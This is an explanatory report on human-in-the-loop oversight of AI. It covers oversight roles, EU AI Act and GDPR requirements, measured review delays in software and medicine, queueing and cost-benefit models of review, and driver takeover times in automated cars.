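# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: what review costs in time, whether it works, and whether delegating ethical reasoning erodes moral capacity

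## What human oversight of AI is and what it is for

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers, hospitals and software companies rely on it as a safeguard where a system's mistakes could hurt someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a nurse who happens to notice a strange result on a screen is providing it only if someone gave the nurse that role and the training for it.

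Gaube and colleagues illustrate their definition with a tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding in the brain. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the tool's output and the images, then quickly decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool for drift, a change in its performance over time.

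The hospital has to choose what role people play in overseeing the tool. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the finding reaches the surgeon only after the radiologist confirms it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The tool might page the surgical team, and the radiologist could cancel the page. With a human *over the loop*, people set goals and limits and review results in aggregate. The hospital sets the probability at which the tool raises an alert, and the safety officer checks every month how many bleeds it missed.

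The same terms apply to a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself. A developer may approve each command, watch the commands run, ready to stop them, or restrict the agent to certain folders and review a weekly summary.

*Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a scoping review, uses the terms more loosely, treating "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as analogous terms for human oversight. Gaube and colleagues instead classify oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight retrains or redesigns the system based on many cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital can use all three at once.

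The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend keeping a human in the loop in medicine, with clinicians reviewing and approving AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes one such system for prostate cancer, in which radiologists confirm, modify or reject the algorithm's reading of an MRI scan using patient information that the algorithm does not have.

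### What the person is there to do

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons for oversight. The practical reason is that people can catch bad outputs and take over when a system fails. The ethical reason is that oversight ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions about people's lives. The legal reason is that statutes require it, but this doesn't explain what legislators wanted oversight to achieve. The practical and ethical reasons give oversight three purposes: catching errors, keeping someone answerable, and bringing moral judgement to the decision.

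One purpose of oversight is to catch errors, as when a radiologist spots a thin bleed that an AI tool scored as unlikely, or sees that a highlighted patch is harmless. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means noticing inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy requires people to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because a reviewer who overrules correct findings adds new errors.

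Answerability concerns who must explain the decision and bear the consequences. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that when a system only supports a decision, responsibility may fall on the physician, who makes the final decision and is expected to verify the output. Hospitals that deploy untested tools and developers whose models are flawed may share the liability. A signature on the report identifies someone to answer for it, regardless of how carefully that person looked at the scan.

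Deciding how to treat a patient takes moral judgement even when the tool is right. Suppose the patient is ninety and frail, and told her daughter last year that she wanted no more surgery. A haemorrhage probability of 97% does not settle whether to operate. Someone has to notice that her wish matters and weigh it against her chances. Setting the alert threshold is also a moral choice, because a lower threshold leads to fewer missed bleeds but more false alarms, and other patients wait while doctors deal with those.

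An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail the others. If a doctor on a night shift must confirm every flag, has a few seconds for each, and clicks "agree" every time, the hospital has someone answerable, but the doctor stops no errors and nobody has considered what the ninety-year-old wanted. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most critical kind of oversight failure, in which people hold "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm" and the organisation has only an illusion of control. A second program that rechecked every scan might well catch more missed bleeds than the tired doctor, but patients could not hold it accountable. An ethics committee that sets the alert threshold applies moral judgement to thousands of cases at once but does not correct individual misread scans.

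### What oversight needs in order to work

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. Their commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, sets four conditions: the clinician must know how the system behaves, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able to intervene in practice.

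The night-shift doctor lacks time, but any of the four can be missing. A doctor who has never learned that the tool does badly on blurred scans lacks knowledge. A junior doctor who must wake a consultant before overruling the tool lacks authority. A doctor who sees the flag only after the tool has sent the patient to theatre lacks the practical ability to intervene.

Sterz and colleagues, whose philosophical account Faas and colleagues build on, give a slightly different list. An overseer is effective if and only if they meet four requirements: causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A reviewer who meets only three of the four is therefore not an effective overseer. The list has no separate entry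 for time, though a reviewer needs more than two seconds to gain epistemic access to a scan. It adds the reviewer's own state of mind, which a job description cannot guarantee.

Faas and colleagues saw how time and motivation interact in four workshops with computer scientists and psychologists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating, even though they had the right expertise. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to focus on borderline cases. The workshops were small and meant to collect ideas for better interfaces, so they don't provide an estimate of how many errors such reviewers miss.

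Most of these conditions are beyond the reviewer's control. A radiologist cannot lengthen her own shift or rewrite the hospital's rules on who may overrule what. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that medical AI governance relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he writes that regulators and accreditation laboratories can do some of the work and hospitals must do some, but a large amount still falls to the provider in the room.

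### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates how people oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement.

Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI for hiring, education, border control or medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

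- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) adds the deployer's half: it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

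Article 14 covers knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, but it sets no minimum time for review, although one could argue that a reviewer with four seconds per case cannot interpret anything correctly. It also doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A person on the loop can satisfy it if that suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

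These requirements don't bind anyone yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules days before their main start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, makes Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, explains that the later date covers medical devices, so a haemorrhage detector would normally have until then. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly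 afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A detector that goes on sale in 2027 only to private clinics could therefore stay outside Article 14 for as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Health data get extra protection, so a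 hospital could let the CT tool alone decide on treatment only with the patient's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in both cases.

Article 22 has a different rationale from Article 14. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity: the law protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision. On that view, even a perfectly accurate automated loan refusal is objectionable, because no person considered the applicant. The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, but it does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being so.

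Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states have resisted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company rely on it even where a human could have made the decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 stands until they finish.

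### The two disputed claims

These laws take for granted that a person's involvement is worth having. Two claims bear on how much of it to keep.

The *speed claim* is that human review usually costs more in delay than it saves in harm, and that the gap grows as models get faster, because a ten-minute wait hardly matters when a task takes a day but accounts for most of the total time when the task takes ten seconds. Review saves more than it costs when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the share of outputs that would do harm, *d* is the share of those that reviewers stop, *H* is the average cost of one such harm, and *C* is the average cost of the delay that review adds to each output. If one output in a thousand is harmful, reviewers stop half of those, and each would have cost €10,000, then review saves an average of €5 per output and is a net loss if the delay costs more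 than that.

This calculation overstates the value of review in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone outperformed people who had access to the same systems, but cautions that such tests do not capture the breadth of clinical practice. Where that result holds, review can be worse than no review even when the delay does no harm. The calculation understates the value of review in another respect, because it counts only errors. Someone who wants a doctor to answer for the decision may accept the delay in return.

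The *moral claim* is that delegating ethical reasoning weakens the human ability to do it. That ability, moral capacity, consists of noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. The claim applies even when the machine gives good advice. Suppose the hospital's software also gave good recommendations about whether to operate on frail patients. If the claim is right, doctors who followed them for ten years would be worse at thinking through such cases themselves and less able to notice when the software got one wrong.

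The speed claim is a reason to remove people from individual decisions, while the moral claim is a reason to keep them engaged in at least the ethical ones. Both could be true, and a hospital would then have to weigh faster treatment now against a later loss of judgement among its doctors. The doctor who clicks "agree" all night addresses neither concern, because patients still wait for a confirmation that involves no moral reasoning.

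## How much time human review costs

Review latency is the time between a system's request for review and the moment it can continue. It consists of the time someone takes to notice the request, recall the task, read the output, decide and set the system going again.

Suppose a coding agent needs approval from the developer in charge to change a company's payments database. She is in a meeting for the first 25 minutes. She then spends 5 minutes working out which of her four sessions the request came from and what she had told the agent to do, 10 minutes reading the proposed change and 5 minutes deciding. The agent takes another 2 minutes to check that nobody else has altered the database in the meantime. The change is delayed by 47 minutes, but the review takes only 20 minutes of the developer's time.

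Human review causes delay and takes effort, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. A louder alert might have got the developer out of her meeting, but she would still have had 20 minutes of work to do. A clearer summary would have reduced that work but would not have got her to it any sooner. Alerts also lose their value when they all look equally urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer at the AI company Anthropic who complained that an agent's alert sounds just as urgent for a trivial problem as for a serious one. The engineer has to open both to tell them apart.

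Reading an AI agent's output can take longer than the agent took to produce it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions. Each instruction led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average, which would take nearly 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Instructions from experts in the subject typically produced 3,200 words, or 13 minutes of reading, compared with 600 words for novices. Nobody needs to read every word of an agent's running commentary, but checking a line of code takes longer than reading a line of prose.

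Software can usually resume quickly after human review, but resuming can be slow if the situation has changed during the wait. For example, if a radiologist confirms a brain bleed two hours after the scan, the surgeon may need a new scan before operating.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how long its AI agents wait for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how jobs at the company changed as staff handed more work to Claude, its AI model. The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars, interviewers' scorecards, and interviews with 17 employees.

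By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that sets out the study's definitions. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. Agent hours include the time of all subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, so three subagents running at once for an hour count as three hours. The ratio shows how much agent activity each employee has to keep track of, not how much useful work agents did compared with people.

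Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person's input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents can produce.

They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They converted the output to words, at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a language model handles), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results by team:

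| Team | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers and researchers who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the AI output. For them, requiring a person to read everything would mean giving up most of that output.

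Employees responded by putting more effort into managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This includes writing standing instructions, planning work for groups of agents, having one agent review another, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. The infrastructure team had the highest share, at 29%. These percentages come from applying an automatic classifier to 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so they describe what people used Claude for. Some coverage, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), wrongly reported the 22% as a share of employees' time.

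Oversight also includes meta-work, which review latency doesn't measure. For example, a developer may spend a morning building a dashboard to supervise her agents without delaying any particular request. Meetings may be part of this work too. The median employee spent 20% more time in them than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to the company's growth and nontechnical hiring, and interprets the figure for technical staff as a sign that people now spend more time on coordination and decisions.

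Anthropic sells the agents the study describes, and it published the figures when a stock market listing looked possible within weeks. Bot Mutiny recounts that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic released totals and charts without the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them. The company also tripled in size in a year and adopted agents earlier and more thoroughly than most employers, so its 80% is a poor guide to the figure at an insurer or a hospital.

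### What an idle agent costs

What the 80% means depends on which waits it includes. If an agent works for two hours and waits for one hour during the day, it is idle for a third of the session. If the developer then goes home and answers its last question 15 hours later, the session has lasted 18 hours and the agent has been idle for 16 of them, or 89%. The percentage rose because she left the session open overnight, even though she was no slower at reviewing.

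The study's count of agent hours excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, which removes nights and most meetings. If the 80% figure also excludes these long waits, it describes people who are at their desks and can't keep up. If it includes them, much of it may reflect that agents are available around the clock and employees are not.

A high idle percentage would not show that employees were slow, even if it excluded nights and meetings. Suppose a developer who never leaves her desk runs a single agent. The agent works for 2.4 minutes and produces 2,400 words, and she reads them all in 9.6 minutes before giving the next instruction. The agent is idle 80% of the time. A faster agent would be idle for an even larger share of the time, though she would be reading at the same pace.

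An idle agent isn't necessarily a loss either. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs nothing in wages and uses little computing power, because the model only runs when it has something to process. Whether the wait is a problem depends on whether someone needs the result sooner and what the developer is doing instead. If she is helping another agent with a more valuable task, it makes sense for the first agent to wait.

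Anthropic's own results show that long waits and large gains can go together, so an employer can't judge the arrangement by the idle figure alone. Commits (saved changes to code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up the new tools. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than handwritten code that the same person committed to the same directory in the same month.

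Time spent waiting for review matters when other people or tasks depend on the answer. A security fix held for six hours leaves customers exposed for that long, and waiting for a signature on a confirmed bleed delays the surgery. If nobody will open a draft report before Monday, holding it over the weekend makes no difference.

### A ceiling on speed

When waiting for people takes up much of a session, it limits how much time a faster agent can save. If an agent spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute session waiting and 20 working, making it ten times faster cuts the work to 2 minutes and the session to 82. Even if the agent worked instantly, the session would still take 80 minutes.

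This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for calculating how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If *w* is the share of time spent waiting and the agent becomes *k* times faster, the session becomes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*) times faster. If *w* is 0.8 and *k* is 10, the session becomes 1.22 times faster. Halving the wait without speeding up the agent would cut the session from 100 minutes to 60.

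The calculation supports the claim that review takes up a larger share of the time as models improve. People account for 98% of the 82-minute session, up from 80%, though they are no slower than before. But the calculation assumes that a faster agent needs the same amount of attention. A more capable agent might ask fewer questions, which would shorten the wait, or take on larger tasks and produce more to read each time it stops.

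Even without human approval, other steps limit how much time a faster model can save. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports timings from a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. One AI session acted as manager and approved the plans, and two other AI systems reviewed each change. No step involved human approval, yet the model was working for only 26% of the time. The rest was test runs, software builds, checks in a simulated phone, other commands and idle time. A model ten times faster would have saved about 3.4 of the 14.6 hours.

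This was one developer's project on one night, and the agent that analysed the logs estimated that it had miscategorised about 10% of the time. But the example shows that a low percentage of working time can have causes other than slow reviewers. Blahunka made a few changes and got twice as many features from the next run.

### Why queues grow so quickly

The reviewer in the 100-minute session served only one agent. Most reviewers serve several agents or colleagues, so a request may have to wait.

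A reviewer who needs five minutes per request on average can clear 12 an hour. Under the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(12 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number of requests that arrive per hour. That average is 10 minutes at 6 arrivals an hour, 30 minutes at 10, and two hours at 11.5.

Increasing arrivals from 10 to 11.5 adds only 15% to the work but makes the delay four times as long, because requests come in bunches. The reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes in the morning to clear requests that will arrive in the afternoon, and when a bunch arrives there is hardly any spare capacity to clear it. At 12 arrivals or more, the backlog grows without limit.

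The model assumes that:

- one reviewer handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and never takes a break;
- requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate;
- review times vary at random around five minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
- nobody withdraws a request, and the reviewer doesn't hurry when the queue is long.

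Real queues don't fit these assumptions exactly, so delays can be shorter or longer. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay at 11.5 arrivals an hour would fall from two hours to just over one. If twenty agents all finished at nine in the morning, it would rise. The least realistic assumption is that reviewers don't hurry as the queue grows. Hurrying shortens the queue, but reviewers check the work less carefully.

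Agents can push a reviewer with spare time close to the limit of what they can handle. A reviewer who gets two requests an hour completes each one an average of six minutes after it arrives. If the people sending the requests produce five times as much, as Anthropic's engineers did by number of commits, the same reviewer gets ten requests an hour and the average rises to 30 minutes.

A second reviewer sharing the queue of 11.5 requests an hour would cut the average turnaround from two hours to about six and a half minutes, but each reviewer would be idle about half the time. Employers therefore have to balance reviewers' idle time against agents' idle time, and keeping reviewers busy 96% of the time means long waits for the agents.

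### How long reviews take in practice

The best measurements of review time come from software development, because code-sharing platforms record when each step happens. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, and the change takes effect when someone merges it into the shared code. Another person often reviews the change before it is merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had given its staff a "2x mandate", and split the time for each pull request into three phases. Coding runs from the first saved change until the author opens the request, pickup then lasts until another person first responds, and review finally lasts until someone merges or closes the request. The study excluded bot responses, which arrive within seconds and would have made pickup look almost instant.

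After the mandate began at this company, AI-written requests spent roughly 20% longer in the review phase than human-written ones, controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. Coding was slightly quicker, and the requests waited only a little longer for a colleague to first look at them. Most of the extra time therefore came after that first look, when people read, decide and wait for corrections. Reviewers left few additional comments, so little of that time can have gone on written discussion.

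Some review time goes to corrections. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Each extra round can add a delay while someone notices the reply and remembers what the change was about.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public projects that already used agents, the median time to merge was lower for agents' requests than for people's in every month. One reason may be that more of the agents' requests were merged without review. The measure also covers only merged requests, so it leaves out the time maintainers spent on changes they rejected. Unlike the company study, it compares medians without matching changes of similar size.

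The averages also combine two different kinds of pull request. Of the 33,707 agent-written pull requests in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 28.3% merged instantly. Others led to long exchanges with maintainers, and some agents never responded to feedback. A team's median review time could fall after it adopted agents, even if its maintainers spent hours on the difficult cases.

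A review can take longer without being more careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, their review latency rose 3.5-fold, but they wrote 22% fewer comments and approved more of the code. The study attributes this to requests waiting longer in the queue and then getting less inspection.

Reviews by other AI systems start much sooner. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found a median of 1.2 minutes to the first AI review when the AI author and reviewer came from different companies, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. GitHub's Copilot was slower, at 17.7 minutes. The study has no matching figures for people, and it measured when reviews began, not how good they were.

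Stanford's health system took eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time to audit two AI models for fairness and reliability, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. A full-time employee works about 1,400 hours in eight months, so the audit took less than a tenth of one person's time over that period. Most of the delay, as with the developer in her meeting, was not work on the review.

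An audit like this examines a model as a whole instead of each recommendation. If each of the two models went on to handle 50,000 patients, the audit would have taken about four seconds of work per patient, which is too short for any doctor to check a recommendation. But the audit wouldn't stop individual mistakes, and if a hospital waited for the result before using a good model, patients would go without its benefits for most of a year.

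### When review pays for itself

The test in the previous section compared the harm that review prevents with the cost of delay. A fuller version adds two costs. Review pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *R* + *D* + *B*

where *p*, *d* and *H* are still the probability of harm, the detection rate and the loss from one harm, *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *D* is the cost of the delay and *B* is the cost of good work that the reviewer wrongly blocks. All three costs are averages per output.

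If one output in 1,000 would cause a $50,000 loss, the expected loss without review is $50 per output. A reviewer who catches 14% of the harmful outputs saves $7 per output, and one who catches 90% saves $45. Measured detection rates vary about this widely, and much of the variation has to do with how people behave when a system is usually right.

Now let the reviewer take five minutes at $60 an hour, which makes *R* $5, and let each hour of delay cost $20. The delay depends on the queue, so the same reviewer can be worth having in a quiet week and not in a busy one:

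| Requests per hour | Average time to complete | Reviewer's time plus delay | Net gain at 14% detection | Net gain at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | $8.33 | −$1.33 | $36.67 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | $15.00 | −$8.00 | $30.00 |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | $45.00 | −$38.00 | $0.00 |

The reviewer who catches 14% loses money at every workload, even before counting wrongly blocked work. The one who catches 90% is well worth having until the queue nears its limit, when delays cancel the whole benefit.

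Wrongly blocked work can cost more than it seems, because harmful outputs are so rare. A reviewer who rejects 1% of good outputs will block about ten good outputs for every harmful one. If each blocked good output costs $200 to redo, *B* is $2 per output, and review in the last row of the table loses money even at 90% detection.

In the busiest case, careless review can also raise the net gain by shortening the queue. Suppose the careful reviewer starts to skim, spends half as long on each request and catches only 14% of the harm. The average time to complete a request drops from two hours to about five minutes, and the net gain rises from nothing to almost $3 per output. Managers who track only cost and speed would see an improvement. Hiring a second careful reviewer raises the net gain far more, to about $32 per output, because detection stays at 90% and the queue nearly disappears. That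 figure assumes both reviewers draw full pay and are idle half the time.

These results depend heavily on *p*. With 10 requests an hour, the careless reviewer breaks even if about 2 in 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the careful reviewer breaks even at about 1 in 3,000. A company that could tell in advance which outputs were riskier would therefore gain by having a person review only those. *H* is often harder to estimate, because a wrongful arrest or a missed bleed has no agreed price, and a company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. A bank that counts its reviewers' wages but not the harm to applicants it wrongly turns down will underestimate how much review it needs.

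The speed claim holds when harms are rare or minor, when reviewers miss most of them, when delay is costly, or when the review queue is overloaded. It fails when harms are serious and reviewers are good and have time to spare. With faster models, each minute of waiting is a larger share of the total task time, but that alone doesn't change whether review is worthwhile. A ten-minute review that prevents $45 of expected loss is worth the same whether the agent worked for a day or ten seconds.

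### When delay is useful

So far *D* has been a cost, but a pause can also improve a decision or give someone time to object to it. EU consumer law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason. Legislators allowed this time for second thoughts even though making every sale final at once would have been simpler for shops.

At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts their doctors to talk with them about treatment and the end of life. The conversation takes time and may lead some patients to decide against further chemotherapy. Scientific American reports that the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic and failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Treatment may have gone ahead faster for those patients,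 but without a conversation that could have spared some of them unnecessary chemotherapy.

People also need time to appeal. The GDPR right to contest an automated decision is more useful before the decision takes effect than after. A tenant who learns on Monday that a landlord's software will cancel her lease on Friday has four days to show that it misidentified her. If the cancellation is immediate, she has to make the same case after losing her home.

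The same delay can help one person and hurt another. If a welfare office waits three weeks before acting on its software's recommendations, someone whose benefits the software recommends stopping keeps receiving them during that time and can send in a missing payslip. Someone applying for the first time goes three weeks without income. The office could act at once on recommendations to pay and wait only before stopping a payment, but it would then sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify.

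A pause helps only if the claimant knows about the recommendation and can respond to it, and someone at the office reads her response before the payments stop. Otherwise, the three weeks give her no chance to change the outcome.

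## Decisions that are due before a person can react

A welfare office can choose how long to wait before it stops a payment. The driver of a car heading for a concrete barrier has no such choice, because speed and distance set the deadline. A person can oversee a single decision only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time a person has to react runs from the first sign they could notice to the last moment when stepping in would still prevent the harm. That moment comes before the harm because a car, for example, needs distance to slow down.

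Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, include this condition in their account of "meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. On their account, people must be able to make informed choices early enough to influence what the system does. How much a person can contribute depends on the length of the window:

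| Time available | Example | What a person can do about the single case |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | An airbag, an automated share trade | Nothing |
| Seconds | A car closing on a stopped lorry | Brake or steer, mostly by habit |
| Minutes | An unknown object approaching an air-defence battery | Check one or two facts |
| Hours or more | A treatment plan, a loan application | Read the file, ask colleagues, hear objections |

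Liu and Xu also propose that people should keep more authority over riskier tasks, with AI acting only as a support tool in the riskiest ones. This rule is a problem when a person can't react in time, however much we would like one to decide. With airbags, for example, a wrong decision can kill, but the bag has to inflate within about 50 milliseconds of impact, so nobody could approve it.

### What a takeover request asks of a driver

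Researchers have studied decisions due within seconds most closely in cars. At Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away and watch a film, and the car issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits. The driver then has to notice the signal, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet back to the controls, and act.

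*Takeover time* is the interval from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate action. The *time budget* is how long the driver has before the car reaches its limit.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long people take when they aren't hurried.

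Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual signal, although few experiments compared them. People were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Drivers on real roads may go weeks without a request, so they are more like people taking over for the first time.

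The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for a safety margin. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, warned that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are the outliers. Nearly all of the 129 experiments used simulators, and only five took place in real cars.

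In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and divided the total time drivers need into takeover time, which ends when the driver starts to act, and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the studies they used for this calculation, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended time budget left another 6 seconds. Recommended totals ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the traffic, the speed and what the researchers counted as a good takeover.

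Giving drivers more warning helps only up to a point. If the request to take over comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. To give 8.65 seconds of warning at 120 km/h, the car would also have to detect a situation it cannot handle from 288 metres away. That is easy if the situation is the end of a mapped motorway, but much harder if it is a ladder lying in the road.

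### Why a fast takeover can still be a bad one

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets produce quick but poor takeovers, in which drivers tend to overreact. Drivers can save little time on moving a foot to the brake, so they have to save most of it by spending less time understanding the situation. A short takeover time therefore doesn't show that the takeover was safe, because the driver may have swerved after one second without checking the next lane.

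Recordings from real roads show that the risk of a collision can keep growing after the driver takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (how long until the cars would touch if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. Half the conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted longer than five.

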